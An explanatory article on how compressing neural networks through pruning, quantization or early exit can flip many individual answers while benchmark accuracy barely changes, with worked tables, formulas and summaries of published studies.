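# How compression changes a model's answers while its accuracy stays the same, and how to detect it

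## Compression, accuracy and the decision boundary

Model compression reduces the computation or memory needed to run a trained neural network, ideally without making its answers worse. A neural network passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Training determines the weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Compression can set some weights to zero (pruning), store weights less precisely (quantization), or stop before the last layer when an earlier one already gives a confident answer (early exit).

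Two models can have the same accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, while getting different questions right. Engineers can miss this difference because they usually compare a compressed model's accuracy with the original's and treat the compressed model as a replacement if the two percentages are close. How often models with the same accuracy get different questions right depends on how a network turns scores into an answer and how close each answer was to coming out differently.

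### From scores to a choice

The last layer of an image classifier produces a score, called a logit, for each possible class. The softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A class with logit *z* gets e^*z* divided by the sum of that quantity over all classes. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit. Similarly, a language model scores every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary at each step, and with random sampling turned off, it outputs the highest-scoring one.

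Multiple-choice tests of language models compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. On MMLU, an exam of about 14,000 four-option questions, the model has to produce a single token, A, B, C or D. When the options are whole phrases, the scoring software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each phrase, as Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues explain in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024).

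The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next one. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a photograph a logit of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.8 for "dog". The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45, so the classifier answers "cat" with a margin of about 0.10 in probability. In log-probability the margin is 0.2, the same as the gap between the logits, because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same sum, which cancels when we subtract the logs. Dutta and colleagues measure the margin in probability, while *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) uses log-probability. Margins below are in log-probability.

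Each photograph can be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper, with similar photographs near each other. The classifier divides the sheet with a curved line and labels everything on one side "cat" and everything on the other "dog". The line, where the two scores are equal, is the decision boundary. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the set of inputs where the top scores tie. With more classes the sheet has more regions and lines, and with real photographs it has thousands of dimensions, but the definition stays the same. Dots near the line tend to have small margins. (The paper uses "margin" for the distance from the dot to the line, a related but different quantity.) In the paper's experiments on three sets of small images, misclassified images were closer to the boundary, on average, than correctly classified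 ones.

Compression shifts the scores, which moves the line while the dots stay where they are. A photograph's label changes if the line passes over its dot. Kiselev (2026) shows in *Boundary-Aware Quantization* that a correct answer cannot change if its margin is above 2η, where η is the most that any score moves. The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the top score falls by η and its rival rises by η. In the cat example, shifts of at most 0.05 leave a margin of at least 0.1. Shifts of 0.15 could bring "cat" down to 1.85 and "dog" up to 1.95, which would change the answer. The answer could also stay the same, since the two scores may move together or further apart.

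When compression moves the decision boundary across a photograph, the photograph's label changes. The compressed model makes a new error if the photograph shows a cat that the original model labelled correctly, and corrects an old error if it shows a dog that the original model mislabelled. Both can happen in the same model, and accuracy changes only by the difference between the number of corrections and the number of new errors.

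A test set samples the input space at a limited number of points, so the decision boundary can move without changing any test answer. Kiselev trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and then stored its weights in 8 bits. The network gave every test image the same label as before. He also laid a grid over a two-dimensional slice of the input space and marked the cells that a boundary crossed before and after compression. The two sets of cells had a Jaccard distance of 0.428, meaning that 57% of the cells marked in either set were marked in both. At 4 bits the overlap was 3%, although accuracy had only fallen from 97.6% to 97.3%. The measure is strict, since a thin line that shifts by one cell shares few cells with its old position, but it detects movement that the test labels don't show.

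Compression can also shift a model's scores while changing few of its answers. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer yes-or-no questions about pictures. Storing the weights in 4 bits changed only 265 of 9,000 answers, but it could move the scores towards those the model produces when given averaged image data instead of the picture.

### Pruning, quantization and early exit

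Pruning sets a share of a network's weights to zero, which amounts to removing them, because a zero weight contributes nothing when the layer multiplies by it (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, 2019). The share of zeros is the network's sparsity. The savings in memory and computing time depend on where the zeros are. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere, and *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) reports that it often brings no matching gain in memory or speed, because current hardware and software cannot exploit scattered zeros. Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns or larger blocks and leaves a smaller, faster network, but without further training it tends to lose more accuracy. A compromise called 2:4 sparsity zeroes two of every four consecutive weights. Recent chips can skip these zeros for a theoretical speedup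 of up to two times, though the gain is smaller in practice. Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (*SpenseGPT*, 2026) pruned only part of each weight matrix this way, to protect accuracy, and generated text up to 1.2 times as fast.

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, by rounding it to a coarser set of values. Some schemes round the activations too. Most work on a finished model without retraining it, but *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that others simulate the rounding during training so the network can adapt. Quantization reliably saves a lot of memory. In *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't*, Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam (2026) gathered public measurements for mid-sized language models and found that 4-bit weights shrink a model with 14 billion parameters from about 28 GB to about 10 GB. The speedup depends on load.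 When a chip serves one request at a time, it spends most of each step fetching weights from memory, and 4-bit weights made one model 2.12 times as fast. When it serves 256 requests together, each fetch is shared among them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so another model ran only 1.02 times as fast. Accuracy on MMLU usually fell by 0.43 to 1.43 points. None of the sources that Kadvani and colleagues collected reported how many answers flipped.

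Early exit lets a network answer before its last layer. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) describes a version for classification in which the model makes a provisional prediction after each layer and returns the first one whose confidence, the probability of the top class, exceeds a preset threshold. When a language model generates text, it makes this decision for every token. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (Liu, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the ideal speedup for a single request as 1 / (1 − *p*(1 − *r*)), where *p* is the share of tokens that exit early and *r* is the fraction of the layers that those tokens pass through. If 90% of tokens exit after a quarter of the layers, the speedup is 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.75), or about 3.1. Liu and colleagues add that current models exit this often only with a large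 loss in quality, and that earlier serving systems lose most of the speedup when they handle many requests together.

Pruning and quantization alter the weights or activations, so they change the computation for every input. Early exit leaves the weights and activations as they are but stops the computation sooner for some inputs. An image that passes through all the layers gets the same answer as it would from the original model, while one that exits early gets the answer of an intermediate layer, which has its own decision boundary. An evaluator can still compare answers in much the same way for all three methods, by giving the same inputs to the original model and to the version that uses less computation.

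### The same 1,000 questions, twice

Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 questions to an original model and to its compressed version and marks each answer right or wrong. Each question then falls into one of four cells: both models are right, both are wrong, only the original is right, or only the compressed version is right.

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
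| **Original model right** | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| **Original model wrong** | 55 | 245 | 300 |
| **Total** | 695 | 305 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 70.0% to 69.5%, a net change of −0.5 percentage points. Yet 115 answers have flipped, 60 from right to wrong and 55 from wrong to right, which is a flip rate of 11.5%. If *b* is the number of questions that only the original model gets right, *c* the number that only the compressed model gets right, and *N* the total number of questions, then the net accuracy change is (*c* − *b*)/*N* and the flip rate is (*b* + *c*)/*N*. A small net change therefore puts hardly any limit on the flip rate, because *b* and *c* can both be large as long as they are nearly equal.

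Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compare this layout to a medical study that measures the same patients before and after treatment. An evaluator who keeps only the totals in the margins of the table loses this pairing and cannot recover the four cells. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on the number of questions that both models get right. That number can be no larger than the lower of the two scores, and no smaller than the sum of the two scores minus the number of questions. For totals of 700 and 695 out of 1,000, it can be anything from 395 to 695. Accuracies of 70.0% and 69.5% are therefore compatible with as few as 5 flipped answers, if the overlap is 695, or as many as 605, if the overlap is 395 and at least one model gets each question right.

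Those are arithmetical limits, and real compressed models are much nearer the lower flip counts. The 11.5% figure is typical. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found a median of 12.0% across 1,707 comparisons from public results.

The table doesn't show where the two models give different wrong answers. On any of the 245 questions that both get wrong, the original may have chosen B and the compressed model D. This is a decision change but not a flip, because the score stays the same. Dutta and colleagues leave such cases out of their flip counts, partly because users may care less about them. They report that including them would have raised their MMLU figure by 43%.

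### What "as good" can mean

Someone who asks whether a compressed model is as good as the original may want to know whether it is as accurate, whether it gives the same answers, or whether it fails on the same people and cases. In the running example, the compressed model is very nearly as accurate, but 115 of its answers differ from the original's, and the table does not show whether the two models fail on the same people and cases.

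Accuracy alone is enough when the job closely matches the benchmark, as Dutta and colleagues concede. If a firm sorts photographs of parcels, tests on a fair sample of those photographs and pays the same for every mis-sorted parcel, it has little reason to care which parcels are mis-sorted. But the match has to be close. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) reports that early exit severely damaged answers to multistep problems but did almost no damage to prose, so a good result on prose would have been a poor guide to performance on multistep problems.

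Keeping the same answers matters when people or software already rely on the original model's behavior. Felicio's examples include regression tests, which check that a new version of a program still behaves like the old one, and systems that store a model's outputs for reuse. For these uses, the 55 newly correct answers are changes like any other. Dutta and colleagues argue more broadly that compression should in general aim to produce a drop-in replacement, so evaluators should measure distance from the original as well as capability. This argument is limited because a perfect copy would repeat all 300 of the original's errors, and a compressed model has to answer differently from the original to improve on it. Dutta and colleagues themselves call flips a warning that may or may not turn into visible harm. Kübler and colleagues object that rounding differences between machines flip some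 answers even without compression, so a flip count needs a baseline before anyone interprets it as damage.

Rababah and colleagues use the word "drift" for the changes that quantization makes to a model's weights. Engineers who monitor deployed systems more often use it for changes in the incoming data over time. Here, "drift" always means a difference between two versions of a model.

Hooker and colleagues asked whether a small loss of accuracy, which looks harmless if all image classes share it, might fall mostly on a few classes. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 questions in the example are about rare diseases, and that these include 30 of the 60 lost answers and 5 of the 55 gained ones. Accuracy on rare diseases then falls by 25 points, while accuracy on the other 900 questions rises by about 2. If the same flips were spread evenly, every hundred questions would lose six right answers and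 gain five or six. Both cases produce the same two-by-two table, with the same accuracy and flip rate. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to record what each question was about, or whom it concerned, and make a separate table for each group.

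## How equal accuracy can hide changed answers

In the two-by-two table, corrections and new errors cancel in the net accuracy change but add up in the flip rate. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) uses the same two measures for models that answer questions about images. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of flips from their direction. If *f* is the share of flips that are corrections, then

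net accuracy change = flip rate × (2*f* − 1)

In the example of 1,000 questions, 55 of the 115 flips were corrections, so *f* is about 0.478 and the net change is 11.5% × (−0.043), or −0.5 points. When *f* is one half, the net change is zero at any flip rate. The flip rate and net change are also enough to calculate corrections, which equal (flip rate + net change)/2, and new errors, which equal (flip rate − net change)/2.

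### Flips in compressed language models

Dutta and colleagues ran the first large study of flips in language models. They applied six quantization schemes, three at 8 bits and three at 4 bits, to five chat models (Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Yi with 6 and 34 billion). They used seven tests, including MMLU, two sets of school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge) and PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks.

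Compression mostly changed accuracy by 0 to 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. The 4-bit version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama, made with the widely used quantization method GPTQ, lost only 0.14 points on MMLU, although 6.49% of its answers flipped. On about 14,000 questions, that makes roughly 465 new errors and 445 corrections, which nearly cancel out. The 13.6% figure is a less clear example of cancellation because that model, the smallest Llama, also lost 2.4 points on MMLU.

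GPTQ at 8 bits flipped only 0.04% to 1.42% of answers across all the models and tests. It rounds the weights and leaves the activations at 16 bits. The other two 8-bit schemes also round the activations, and they flipped 2.5% to 13.6% of answers on MMLU. The label "8-bit" is therefore a poor guide to how many answers have changed.

Flips were rarer on easier tests. The lowest-precision scheme flipped 5.7% to 10.9% of answers on MMLU but 3.8% to 6.7% on PIQA, where the models scored higher. Flips were most common on GSM8K, a set of math word problems that a model solves by writing out several steps. Cohere's Command R+ model scored 69.5% on GSM8K both before and after 8-bit quantization, yet 12.4% of its answers flipped. At 4 bits its score fell to 50.3%. Frequent flips at 8 bits were not always followed by such a large fall, since the largest Llama (in its non-chat version) flipped 14.3%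 of its answers at 8 bits but lost only about 2 points at 4 bits.

Pruning gave similar results, though Dutta and colleagues tested it on fewer models and tasks. Earlier researchers had reported that a model's last few layers can be removed without lowering its benchmark accuracy. When Dutta and colleagues removed layers from the 13-billion-parameter Llama, flips on MMLU rose almost linearly with the number removed, and the rise began before accuracy changed. With Wanda, a method that prunes individual weights, flips also rose steadily with sparsity, while accuracy barely changed.

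All these figures exclude answers that changed from one wrong option to another. Counting those changes would raise the totals by 41% on ARC and 19% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, compared with 43% on MMLU. Dutta and colleagues left them out because when a model writes its own answer instead of choosing an option, two wrong answers rarely match word for word, so nearly every question that both models got wrong would count as a change.

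Cancellation also affects perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative log-probability the model gives to the tokens that actually come next. Compression raises some of these log-probabilities and lowers others, so the average can stay the same. Dutta and colleagues illustrated this by adding random noise to a model's log-probabilities. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 even with the strongest noise, while the share of tokens the model would have predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. They offer this as an analogy and say they are unsure whether real compression behaves like random noise.

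### Why corrections nearly match new errors

It is hard to see why compression would repair almost as many wrong answers as it breaks right ones. Most models in the study had more right answers than wrong ones on most tests, so there were more answers to break than to repair. And on a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right.

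Dutta and colleagues use margins to explain why the changes nearly balance. Compression more easily changes answers with small margins. On MMLU, the largest Llama chat model had an average margin (here in probability) of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. In the lowest-precision 4-bit version, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong answers changed.

We can use the paper's figures to check whether this is enough. The original model got 63.17% of the questions right. After compression, 5.0% of its right answers became wrong, and 13.2% of its wrong answers changed to a different option. Out of every 100 questions, that is about 3.16 right answers lost and 4.86 wrong answers changed. For accuracy to stay the same, 3.16 of those 4.86, or 65%, would have to become right. If one in three did, there would be only 1.62 corrections, and accuracy would fall by about 1.5 points.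 It actually fell by 0.78 points, because about half of the changed wrong answers became right.

More generally, if *a* is the original's accuracy, *r* the share of right answers that change and *w* the share of wrong answers that change, corrections balance new errors when a share *ar* / ((1 − *a*)*w*) of the changed wrong answers become right. The same calculation is possible for all five chat models with this 4-bit scheme:

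| Model | Original accuracy on MMLU | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed | Share that had to become right for balance | Share that became right | Net change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 12.8% | 19.9% | 58% | 43% | −1.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.5% | 8.7% | 16.9% | 59% | 43% | −1.31 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.2% | 5.0% | 13.2% | 65% | 50% | −0.78 |
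| Yi 6B | 63.0% | 10.3% | 23.9% | 73% | 50% | −2.07 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9% | 6.0% | 19.4% | 92% | 60% | −1.57 |

The small margins of wrong answers therefore explain only part of the effect. The rest is that changed wrong answers become right 43% to 60% of the time, well above the "slightly higher odds than random" that Dutta and colleagues describe. They point out that the remaining options are not equally likely. When a model answers wrongly, the right option is probably often its second choice, and a small disturbance is most likely to swap the first two. Even so, all five models lost more right answers than they gained.

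Average margins also don't explain at least one case. On ARC Challenge, the smallest Llama had nearly the same average margin for right answers (0.042) as for wrong ones (0.039). If right and wrong answers had changed at the same rate, about four in five of the changed wrong answers would have had to become right to keep accuracy unchanged. But accuracy rose by 0.68 points at 4 bits, with 9.2% of answers flipped. The number of answers with margins close to zero probably matters more than the average margin.

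As models get more accurate, corrected answers are less able to offset new errors and hide the changes, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct. Yi 34B was right on three-quarters of the questions. For its accuracy to stay the same, 92% of its changed wrong answers would have had to become right. In a model that scores 95%, wrong answers would have to change 19 times as often as right ones, even if every changed wrong answer became right.

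Harsher compression can also cause more new errors than corrections, which lowers accuracy. *Beyond Reconstruction Loss in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) compares the answers of InternVL2, a model that takes both images and text, before and after compressing its weights to 3 bits. Under one of the three methods tested, 15.9% of the wrong answers became right and 7.0% of the right ones became wrong. But the original model had more than three right answers for every wrong one, so there were 63 corrections for every 100 new errors. The other two methods produced 59 and 68 corrections per 100 new errors.

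### What public test records show

Unlike Dutta and colleagues, who chose their own models and tests, Singh collected question-by-question results that other people had already published. Each of the 1,707 comparisons pairs a compressed model with its original on one test, or on one part of a larger test, such as a single MMLU subject. Singh kept a question only if both models had received exactly the same prompt. For some leaderboard entries, the original and the compressed model had no questions in common, so the published difference between their scores came from two different tests.

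The median flip rate, 12.0%, was about five times the median net change of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons, or 8.5%, the two models had identical accuracy. These comparisons had a median flip rate of 7.2%, and only 17 had no flips. The most extreme was a 4-bit model on an MMLU subject with 198 questions, where 34 correct answers became wrong and 34 wrong answers became correct. Singh warns that exact ties are more likely on short tests and that this case is not typical.

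The records come from two sources. The older source is an archive of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking to which volunteers submitted compressed versions of models from 2023. It has 1,398 comparisons, with a median flip rate of 13.7% and a median net change in accuracy of 2.6 points. The newer source has 309 comparisons from one vendor, Red Hat's Neural Magic, which compressed Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Its median flip rate was 4.8% and its median net change was 0.9 points. In both sources, flips were about 5.2 times the net change.

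Singh concludes that better methods disturb models less, but that the same proportion of the disturbance stays hidden. In the newer records, however, chance alone could produce much the same ratio of flips to accuracy change. On one of the vendor's tests, which has 250 questions, a flip rate of 4.8% means 12 flips. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, the number of flips in each direction would typically differ by two or three, changing accuracy by about 1 point, close to the 0.9 points in the records. Only 6.1% of the newer comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, compared with 26.5% of the older ones. The ratio should also be higher on longer tests, because chance imbalances grow more slowly than the number of flips. It was 46 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama on all of MMLU, so a factor of five mainly describes tests with up to a few hundred questions.

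The data are also selective, because the older records include a comparison only if somebody submitted both the original and the compressed model, and the newer ones come from a vendor's tests of its own products. The two sources also differ in the tests used and in the size and age of the models, so the fall from 13.7% to 4.8% can't be attributed to better compression alone. Singh describes the collection as a record of the evidence in circulation, not a sample of how quantization behaves in general.

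### Agreement on right answers

Rababah and colleagues use the same table's count of questions that both models get right. They call this count, as a share of all questions, "correctness agreement". The flip rate equals the sum of the two accuracies minus twice this agreement. The researchers compressed four models to between 8 and 2 bits and tested them on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande. In Winogrande, the model has to work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to.

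On Winogrande, Vicuna-7B scored 52% both before and after 6-bit quantization, but the two versions were both right on only 29.4% of the questions, a flip rate of 45%. The original model's score was close to the 50% expected from guessing on a two-option test, which makes the flip rate less alarming. Two unrelated models with 52% accuracy would both be right on about 27% of the questions, so the original had little stable behavior for compression to preserve.

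The paper's largest claim, that 31.8% of Mistral-7B's decisions on ARC flipped, needs more correction. The figure comes from subtracting the highest agreement, 68.2%, from 100%, so it includes questions that both models got wrong. Without those questions, the flip rate is 15.4%. Most of these flips were from right to wrong, and accuracy fell from 80.8% to 71.0%, so this is not a case of equal accuracy.

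Llama-3.1-8B lost 17 points on ARC when it was compressed to 8 bits, then lost nothing more between 8 and 4 bits. Vicuna-7B gained more than 10 points at 8 bits and then also stayed level. Rounding errors should grow as the number of bits falls, so a single jump at the first step suggests that the original models were run with different software or prompts from the compressed versions. If so, the flip counts include the effects of that difference as well as those of compression.

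A later study with several of the same authors, *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026), reports much lower figures. It used the same compression software and two of the same models, but different tests. Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.3% on PIQA before compression and 77.2% in one 4-bit format, with 4.1% of answers flipped. Across the three larger models, 4-bit versions flipped between 2.5% and 6.1% of answers on PIQA and MMLU. One of those models, Teuken-7B, flipped 1.05% of its MMLU answers at 8 bits. These results are in line with those of Dutta and colleagues and with Singh's newer records.

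Qamar and colleagues also found two small models whose answers never flipped because they answered "true" to every question on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no answers, at every precision from 16 bits to 2. Both models scored 62.2% each time because that is the share of questions whose answer is "true". A flip rate of zero is therefore reassuring only if the original model's answers depended on the questions.

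### Whether balanced flips do any harm

Flips are arguably harmless when accuracy holds, because as many answers have improved as have got worse. Nikolić and colleagues found some support for this when they tested 28 compressed versions of one model and 41 of another on coding, mathematics and other tasks. They measured each version's distance from its original by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each token. Among the mildly compressed versions, those further from the original had more flips, but their scores were not reliably lower (the correlations between distance and score were 0.00 and −0.24). Greater distance was associated with lower scores only when compression was severe. The study included only 16 or 17 mildly compressed versions of each model, so it could have missed a modest effect.

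Dutta and colleagues argue that multiple-choice accuracy is too narrow a test. They also tested their models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations in which the second request builds on the first, and had GPT-4 score the replies out of ten. The largest Llama model scored 7.43 before compression, and its three 4-bit versions scored between 6.80 and 7.02, although none of them had lost more than 0.8 points on MMLU. Scores dropped more on the second request, where the original model scored 7.35 and one 4-bit version scored 6.39. Among the larger models, those with more flips on MMLU tended to lose more on MT-Bench.

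MT-Bench scores are noisy, however. The 13-billion-parameter Llama's score rose from 6.52 to 6.86 under one 8-bit scheme, and Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to GPT-4 being an unreliable judge. Some of the losses are no larger than that gain. For example, the 8-bit GPTQ version of the largest Llama lost 0.21 points even though only 0.26% of its MMLU answers had flipped. Either the judge's noise accounts for that loss, or the model got worse in a way that the flip rate didn't reflect.

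Dutta and colleagues also read the largest Llama's replies themselves, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They found about 30 questions with similar problems and describe ten of them. The 4-bit model did not begin a story with the sentence it was given, and it included a 1954 book in a list meant to start after 1980. Some of their judgments are open to dispute. When asked what happens to a satellite's orbit when its speed decreases, the original model answered that the orbit would widen and take longer, and both compressed models answered that it would shrink. They mark the original as correct, but its explanation is also faulty, because it says that the satellite's potential energy stays constant and then that the satellite must climb. On another question, the 4-bit model was right and the 8-bit model was wrong. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their reading was subjective and may not be representative.

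The MT-Bench results are still evidence that a model can keep its multiple-choice accuracy while getting worse at conversation. They don't show that balanced flips cause the decline, because the conversation scores themselves fell. Anyone planning to use a compressed model for conversation would learn more from testing it on conversations than from counting its flips on MMLU.

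## Why quantization changes answers the model was unsure of

Quantization changes each weight slightly, and these errors shift the model's final scores. An answer changes when the shift is large enough to overcome its margin, which is its lead over the next-highest score. Answers the model was unsure of have small margins, so they change most often, even if the shifts are equally large on every input.

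### From a rounded weight to a shifted score

Quantization software usually splits each row of weights into groups, often of 128, and rounds each group on its own scale. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, describe the simplest method, round-to-nearest. It divides the range between the group's smallest and largest weights into 2^*b* − 1 equal steps, where *b* is the number of bits, and moves every weight to the nearest step.

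Suppose the weights in a group run from −1 to 1. Four bits divide that range into 15 steps, each about 0.133 (2/15) wide, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.067. Eight bits divide it into 255 steps, each about 0.0078 wide, so rounding moves a weight by at most about 0.004.

Now suppose one weight in the group is 8. The range becomes −1 to 8, so at 4 bits the step for the whole group is 9/15, or 0.6, which is 4.5 times as large as it was without the outlier. The other weights still lie between −1 and 1, but they now round to one of only four values (−1, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.8) and can move by up to 0.3.

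Smaller groups limit the number of weights that an outlier affects, but every group stores its own scale and offset. Khan and T tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. With 4-bit weights in groups of 128, which take 4.25 bits per weight, 50.6% of its answers differed from those of an 8-bit copy. Groups of 32 lowered this to 44.0% but took 5 bits per weight. Accuracy also fell in the version with groups of 128, from 49.5% to 36.8%. A 6-bit copy kept its accuracy, at 49.8%, but 15.8% of its answers changed.

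A layer multiplies each weight by an activation and adds up the results, so changing one weight by *e* changes the sum by *e* times its activation. Some errors are positive and others negative, so they largely cancel. With 128 activations of size 1 and errors spread evenly between −0.067 and 0.067, the sum typically changes by about 0.4, although it would change by 8.5 if every error had the maximum size and the same sign. With rounding steps of 0.6, the errors range from −0.3 to 0.3 and the sum typically changes by about 2.

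The next layer takes these slightly wrong sums as inputs and adds its own rounding errors. By the last layer, every logit has moved. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so moving them all by the same amount would leave the probabilities unchanged. The answer is at risk only when the gap between the top two logits shrinks.

Activations can have outliers too, which matters when a scheme rounds them as well as the weights. In *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024) rounded both to 8 bits by the simplest method. Of the models they tested, only the older OPT 6.7B got clearly worse. Command-R, with 35 billion parameters, lost almost nothing, so they attribute extreme outliers to older training methods rather than model size. However, *DuQuant* (2024) cites evidence that newer models, including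 Llama and Mistral, still have very large activations in particular layers.

Engineers can also quantize the key-value cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Rounding the cache changes the information that later tokens get from earlier ones, even if the weights stay the same. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights, activations and cache of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model together in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*. At 8 bits, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, stayed close to the original's, but at 4 bits it fell from 85.6% to 66.4%. The experiment doesn't show how much of that loss came from the cache.

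### How many decisions a shift changes

Felicio derives a formula for the share of decisions that compression changes. Let *g* be the log-probability margin between the model's first choice and the runner-up, and Δ*g* the change compression makes to it. The runner-up overtakes the first choice when *g* + Δ*g* < 0, which happens when compression reduces the margin by more than *g*.

Suppose that compression moves every margin by exactly 0.4, upwards half the time and downwards half the time. A decision changes only if its margin is below 0.4 and shifts downwards. The share of decisions with margins that small depends on the density of margins near zero, ρ, which is the share of decisions per unit of margin. Felicio estimates that ρ is 0.097 for the model Gemma-3-4B, so about 0.097 × 0.4, or 3.9%, of its decisions have margins below 0.4. Half of these shift downwards, so about 1.9% of all decisions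 change, or 19 in every 1,000 tokens.

Real shifts differ in size, but each size contributes in proportion, so the average can stand in for the fixed 0.4:

share of decisions that change ≈ ρ × (average size of Δ*g*) / 2

The formula depends on four assumptions:

- Shifts go up as often as down.
- The size of a shift doesn't depend on the margin.
- Shifts are small compared with the spread of margins, so the density is about the same from zero up to the size of the shift.
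- Only the runner-up can overtake the first choice.

Doubling either the average shift or the density of near-ties doubles the number of changed answers. This fits Dutta and colleagues' finding that flips are rarer on easier tests, where a model has fewer close decisions.

Felicio tested the first assumption on 372 altered versions of language models, most of them compressed and some with random noise added to their weights. In the median version, 50.4% of decisions with margins below 1 shifted downwards, and in nine out of ten versions the share was between 48.8% and 52.3%. The formula also predicted the number of changes well, with median ratios of observed to predicted changes ranging from 0.93 to 1.09 across five collections of text.

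The formula is this accurate partly because two errors offset each other. It overestimates the number of changes because larger margins are less common. It also leaves out cases where a third token overtakes the first choice, which lowers the estimate. Swaps between the top two tokens made up about 87% of the changes.

The formula fails at very low precision. When Felicio rounded weights to 2 bits, 94% to 100% of decisions changed. If only the runner-up could replace the top token, and shifts in the gap between them were symmetric, at most half of decisions could change, because widening the gap never changes a decision. At 2 bits, the shifts are so large that many other tokens can win.

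At the other extreme, some decisions have no margin because the 16-bit format that many models use stores logits so coarsely that the top two were exactly equal in 0.15% to 6.21% of steps. Even a tiny disturbance can change these decisions. Felicio recalculated the final logits at 32 bits before measuring margins so that ties would not distort the estimate of ρ.

These measurements give both models the same preceding text at every step. When a model writes freely, one changed token alters the text that all later tokens depend on. If 1.9% of decisions changed independently, a 200-token answer would have a 98% chance of containing at least one change. The real chance is lower because changes cluster. A differently worded answer can also still reach the same conclusion. But the greater chance of a change in longer answers helps explain why Dutta and colleagues found the most flips on math problems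 that the model solves in several written steps.

Lotfi and colleagues compared an original model with a version with 3-bit weights on each token of such written reasoning. The two models' probabilities tended to differ more where the original model was more uncertain (the rank correlation between KL divergence and uncertainty was 0.92).

Quantization can change the probabilities of uncertain tokens more even if it doesn't disturb their logits more, because the same shift in the logits has a larger effect on probabilities that are close to even. If the gap between the logits of two options shifts by 0.4, an option at 50% can fall to 40%, while one at 99% falls only to 98.5%.

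The uncertain tokens were often words that a model uses when it starts to reconsider, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". On MATH-500, the 3-bit model wrote an average of 23,400 tokens per problem, compared with the original's 5,200, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%. In 139 of its 265 errors, it had reached the right answer and then abandoned it, compared with 19 of the original's 72. When Lotfi and colleagues lowered the scores of 50 such words, these errors fell by up to 58%, which suggests that the extra reconsidering caused many of them. With 4-bit weights, accuracy and length stayed close to the original's.

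### How GPTQ and AWQ use calibration data

Round-to-nearest treats all weights alike, but a rounding error matters more if the weight is usually multiplied by a large activation. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ therefore run a sample of text, called the calibration data, through the original model and record the activations. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) describes the usual choice as 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, taken at random from web text or from the model's training data.

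GPTQ and several pruning methods aim to minimize ‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖², the squared difference between a layer's outputs before and after compression, where *W* is the layer's weights, *X* its inputs on the calibration data and *Ŵ* the compressed weights. Only the outputs have to match, so an error in one weight can offset an error in another. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence, adjusting the remaining ones to compensate for the errors so far.

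A layer with two inputs shows the benefit and the risk. Suppose the two inputs are always equal in the calibration data, and rounding raises the first weight by 0.05. GPTQ can lower the second weight by 0.05 so that the errors cancel on every calibration example. But for an input where the first value is 1 and the second is −1, the errors add up to 0.10, whereas the error would have been 0.05 without the adjustment.

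AWQ uses the calibration data to find the inputs with large activations. It multiplies the weights for those inputs by a factor before rounding and divides the activations by the same factor, so their product stays the same. Doubling a weight before rounding halves the effect of the rounding error on the output, as long as the group's steps don't get wider. An input whose activations are small in the calibration data but large in use doesn't get this protection.

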